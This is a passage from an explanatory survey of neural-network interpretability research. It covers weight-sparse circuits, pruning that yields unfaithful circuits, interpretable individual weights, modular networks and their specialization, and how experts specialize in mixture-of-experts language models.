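For a given total number of weights, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues couldn't scale the method past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better software could narrow this gap, but modern chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros in irregular places interrupt those blocks.

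In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls weight sparsity a straightforward way to ensure sparse interactions, but says it comes at "a terrible cost". A year after the original study, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes scale and computing power as obstacles.

The team doesn't expect to build leading models this way, so it also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. It trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before each attention step and each MLP. Training rewarded accurate translations, and it rewarded the combined models for giving the dense model's usual predictions when one ran the early layers and the other ran the rest.

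The researchers then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

These interventions show that a direction in the dense model influences its choice of quotation mark, but not that the model computes the choice with the same circuit. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a reason for caution. After further training made a trained GPT-2's attention sparse, its circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%, so the extra training had partly reorganized the computation.

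### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Pruning can also misrepresent the sparse model itself. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) first used pruning to find a circuit that completes "when Rita went home, …" with "she", or with "he" for a male name. About ten nodes were enough. Drori then used the method to look for a circuit that answers "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, which makes no sense as English. It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task did need a larger circuit, which is some reassurance, but there is no reason for the model to contain such a circuit, and the search had assembled it from parts that serve other purposes.

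Even on sensible tasks, pruning could change a node's role. One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one. In another circuit, pruning removed the queries and keys that made an attention head attend to the name. The head then attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the values it kept were near zero at every token except the name.

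The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first person's gender. In the examples that Drori used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also produce the right pronoun by using the opposite of the second person's gender. The two rules give different pronouns when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs met the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender sentences, so they were using the second person's gender instead of the first's.

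Drori stresses that this is a fault in the pruning, not in sparse training. It may not apply fully to the OpenAI circuits. Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that using their average activity would have been more faithful. Using the average left about 100 nodes in the circuit for the simple pronoun task.

Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damages its performance on the task. This shows that the nodes matter, but they can still do something different in the full model from what they do in the pruned version. The mistakes on long lists are better evidence because they occurred in the unpruned model. A reader of Drori's post proposed a stricter pruning method that removes the other nodes in random or deliberately difficult combinations, rather than all together, so that a circuit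 would be less able to rely on the removed nodes cancelling one another out.

### Describing individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one MLP weight at a time, recorded where in a large body of text the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. For one weight, the rule was "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

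They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. A rule passed if the first restoration recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and the second recovered at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, since a rule that always applies would explain nothing. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights whose rules passed on one new sample of text, and the percentage whose rules passed reliably across ten.

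| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse models do much better, and the gap is larger on the stricter test. The absolute figures are less certain, because changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the figures by up to 30 percentage points. Most nonzero weights still lack a reliable rule. Some of these weights might have roles that the rules couldn't express, since most rules covered only a token and its immediate neighbours.

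One neuron in OpenAI's model seemed to detect numbers. Its nine incoming weights had separate conditions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The label "detects numbers" was right but left out most of how the neuron worked.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies weight-sparse training to a different task, predicting steps in computer-checked proofs. At most 90% of the weights in its models are zero, so these models are far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest ones.

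### Modules with a known division of labour

A designer can also divide a network into modules and let training determine what each one does. On real data nobody knows the right division, so *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) uses invented tasks for which it is known. In the simplest task, the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that identifies the rule to apply. The correct output is α_c x₁ + β_c x₂, so one rule might add the numbers and another subtract them.

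They compared four kinds of network:

- an undivided network
- a modular network, in which each module gives an answer and a weight for that answer, and the output is the weighted average
- a modular network whose weights depend only on the rule label, so the two numbers can't distract it
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule.

Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules, from 2 to 32. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks, including recurrent and attention-based networks with rules suited to each type.

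They measured two ways the division of labour can fail. Collapse means some modules do little or nothing. With R equally common rules, one measure of collapse is 1 − R × p_min, where p_min is the average weight of the least-used module. Poor specialization means knowing the rule doesn't tell an observer which module is at work. One measure of this is 1 − I / log R, where I is the mutual information between rule and module, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Both scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

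Three hypothetical networks with three rules and three modules, A, B and C, show why both measures are necessary:

| Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Collapse | Poor specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | B | 1 | 0.42 |
| A, B and C equally | A, B and C equally | A, B and C equally | 0 | 1 |

A third measure compared how the network used its modules with the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. Mittal and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to find this assignment because modules, like slots, have no fixed order.

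The networks with assigned modules usually performed best, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks did only slightly better than the undivided ones. With only a few rules, undivided networks often did as well as modular ones. The ordinary modular networks specialized better than random assignment would, but they were far from having one module per rule, and both collapse and poor specialization got worse as the number of rules grew. Making the weights depend only on the rule label helped a little.

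A good solution therefore existed, but training didn't find it. One likely reason is that every module also receives the rule label, so a single module can learn several rules, and training rewards only the final answer. Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each network. Tuning them might have narrowed the gap, but the tasks were much simpler than real ones.

An architecture diagram would look the same for all three networks in the table. The boxes in it are hypotheses about function, and researchers have to test them as they would a claim about a neuron or a direction. The capsules that died or sent their output to the same place for every image failed such a test.

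### Addition learned twice

A network without built-in modules might still form its own, with one set of weights for each function. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber looked for such sets in trained networks. They froze the weights and, for each function, trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Because every weight kept adds a penalty, the mask should keep only those the function needs.

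In the main experiment, a network received four numbers and had to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The operation is the same, but each sum has its own input and output units. A tidy solution would use one adder for both sums. The table shows the accuracy on each sum after applying a mask trained on a + b, and after removing the weights that the mask had kept.

| Network | Weights in use | a + b | c + d |
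|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | All the others | 20% | 94% |
| Recurrent | Those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Recurrent | All the others | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights. The feedforward network processed one pair of numbers at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both sums. Masks can find functions that a network doesn't really have, as Drori's nonsense task shows, but that can't easily explain this result. Removing the weights for one sum left the other nearly intact, and this test didn't involve searching for a circuit that computes the other sum.

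In another experiment, a network added or multiplied two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. Whether functions shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on whether they did the same thing. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it is hard for networks to send data from different sources to one module because the weights that carry the data also transform it.

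The same problem may limit how well networks handle new combinations. The researchers trained networks to translate every kind of command, including combinations such as "jump twice", into actions. They then trained a mask on examples that contained "jump" only by itself. The mask removed weights that the network needed for combinations with "jump", even though the examples still showed how "twice" works with other verbs. A network with general rules should have kept those weights. In the recurrent network's output layer, the mask removed almost half the weights for the action "jump".

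Someone who finds an adder in a network therefore can't assume that it does all the adding. The same difficulty arises in Hinton's example of the eye and the headlight, since two reserved capsules have to learn similar things separately.

### What an expert is for

Mixture-of-experts language models are the most widely used networks with separate modules. The router learns to choose experts without subject labels, so despite the name, an expert need not specialize in a subject such as medicine or law.

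In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in broad topics or particular words. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it added the most to the residual stream, and a language model wrote a one-sentence label. Another language model then used the label to distinguish passages in which the expert was active from passages in which other experts were. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is lowered by both missed passages and false alarms. The score was above 0.8 for most experts in three models.

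They also measured how unevenly each expert promotes different groups of words, compared with the average for its layer. In the late layers, the scores were much higher with 5,000 narrow groups of words than with 10 broad ones, which they take as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. But the gap is partly due to the measure itself, because dividing words more finely tends to raise such a score by revealing differences that cancel out within a broad group.

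Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, partly from the same model, OLMoE-1B-7B. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict when the router chooses a given expert, and sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one group if it had a single topic, and into about 16.6 if the features were random. The averages were 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, so experts are somewhat more coherent than chance but cover many unrelated subjects.

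Both findings could be right because they describe different things. Herbst and colleagues labelled experts by the passages where they contribute most, while Lasy and colleagues examined everything that helps predict when the router picks them. The router might pick an expert for many kinds of text even if that expert contributes strongly to only a few. A task such as closing brackets can also occur in texts on many subjects, which would spread its features over several groups. In gpt-oss-20b, descriptions that combined several features predicted the use of experts better than descriptions based on individual tokens (scores of 0.49 and 0.30), but even the better score leaves much unexplained.

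Developers usually penalize uneven use of the experts, to prevent the kind of collapse that Mittal and colleagues saw. This penalty can make experts less specialized by topic, as in the last row of the table of hypothetical networks. If a batch of training text covers only a few topics, the penalty pushes the router to spread each topic over many experts.

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue that any specialization comes from how the model arranges its token vectors, which needn't match human topics. The router computes each expert's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's vector, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. When different models answered the same question, their choices of experts overlapped by about 60%, no more than for unrelated questions. In deeper layers, unrelated inputs activated nearly the same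 experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) likewise describes a "standing committee" of experts that serves every domain.

These results make a label such as "the medical expert" unlikely to be right, but narrower labels like "closes LaTeX brackets" could still be right. Herbst and colleagues tested some of the narrower labels by writing new sentences to match them. For most of these sentences, the labelled expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, 80% of the time the router did not select the labelled expert.

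This test measures an expert's contribution without removing the expert. To learn whether a model depends on that expert to close brackets, researchers would have to switch it off and see whether bracket closing gets worse by more than other abilities do. If the model still closed its brackets, the expert's label might still be correct, because another expert could have learned to do the same thing.
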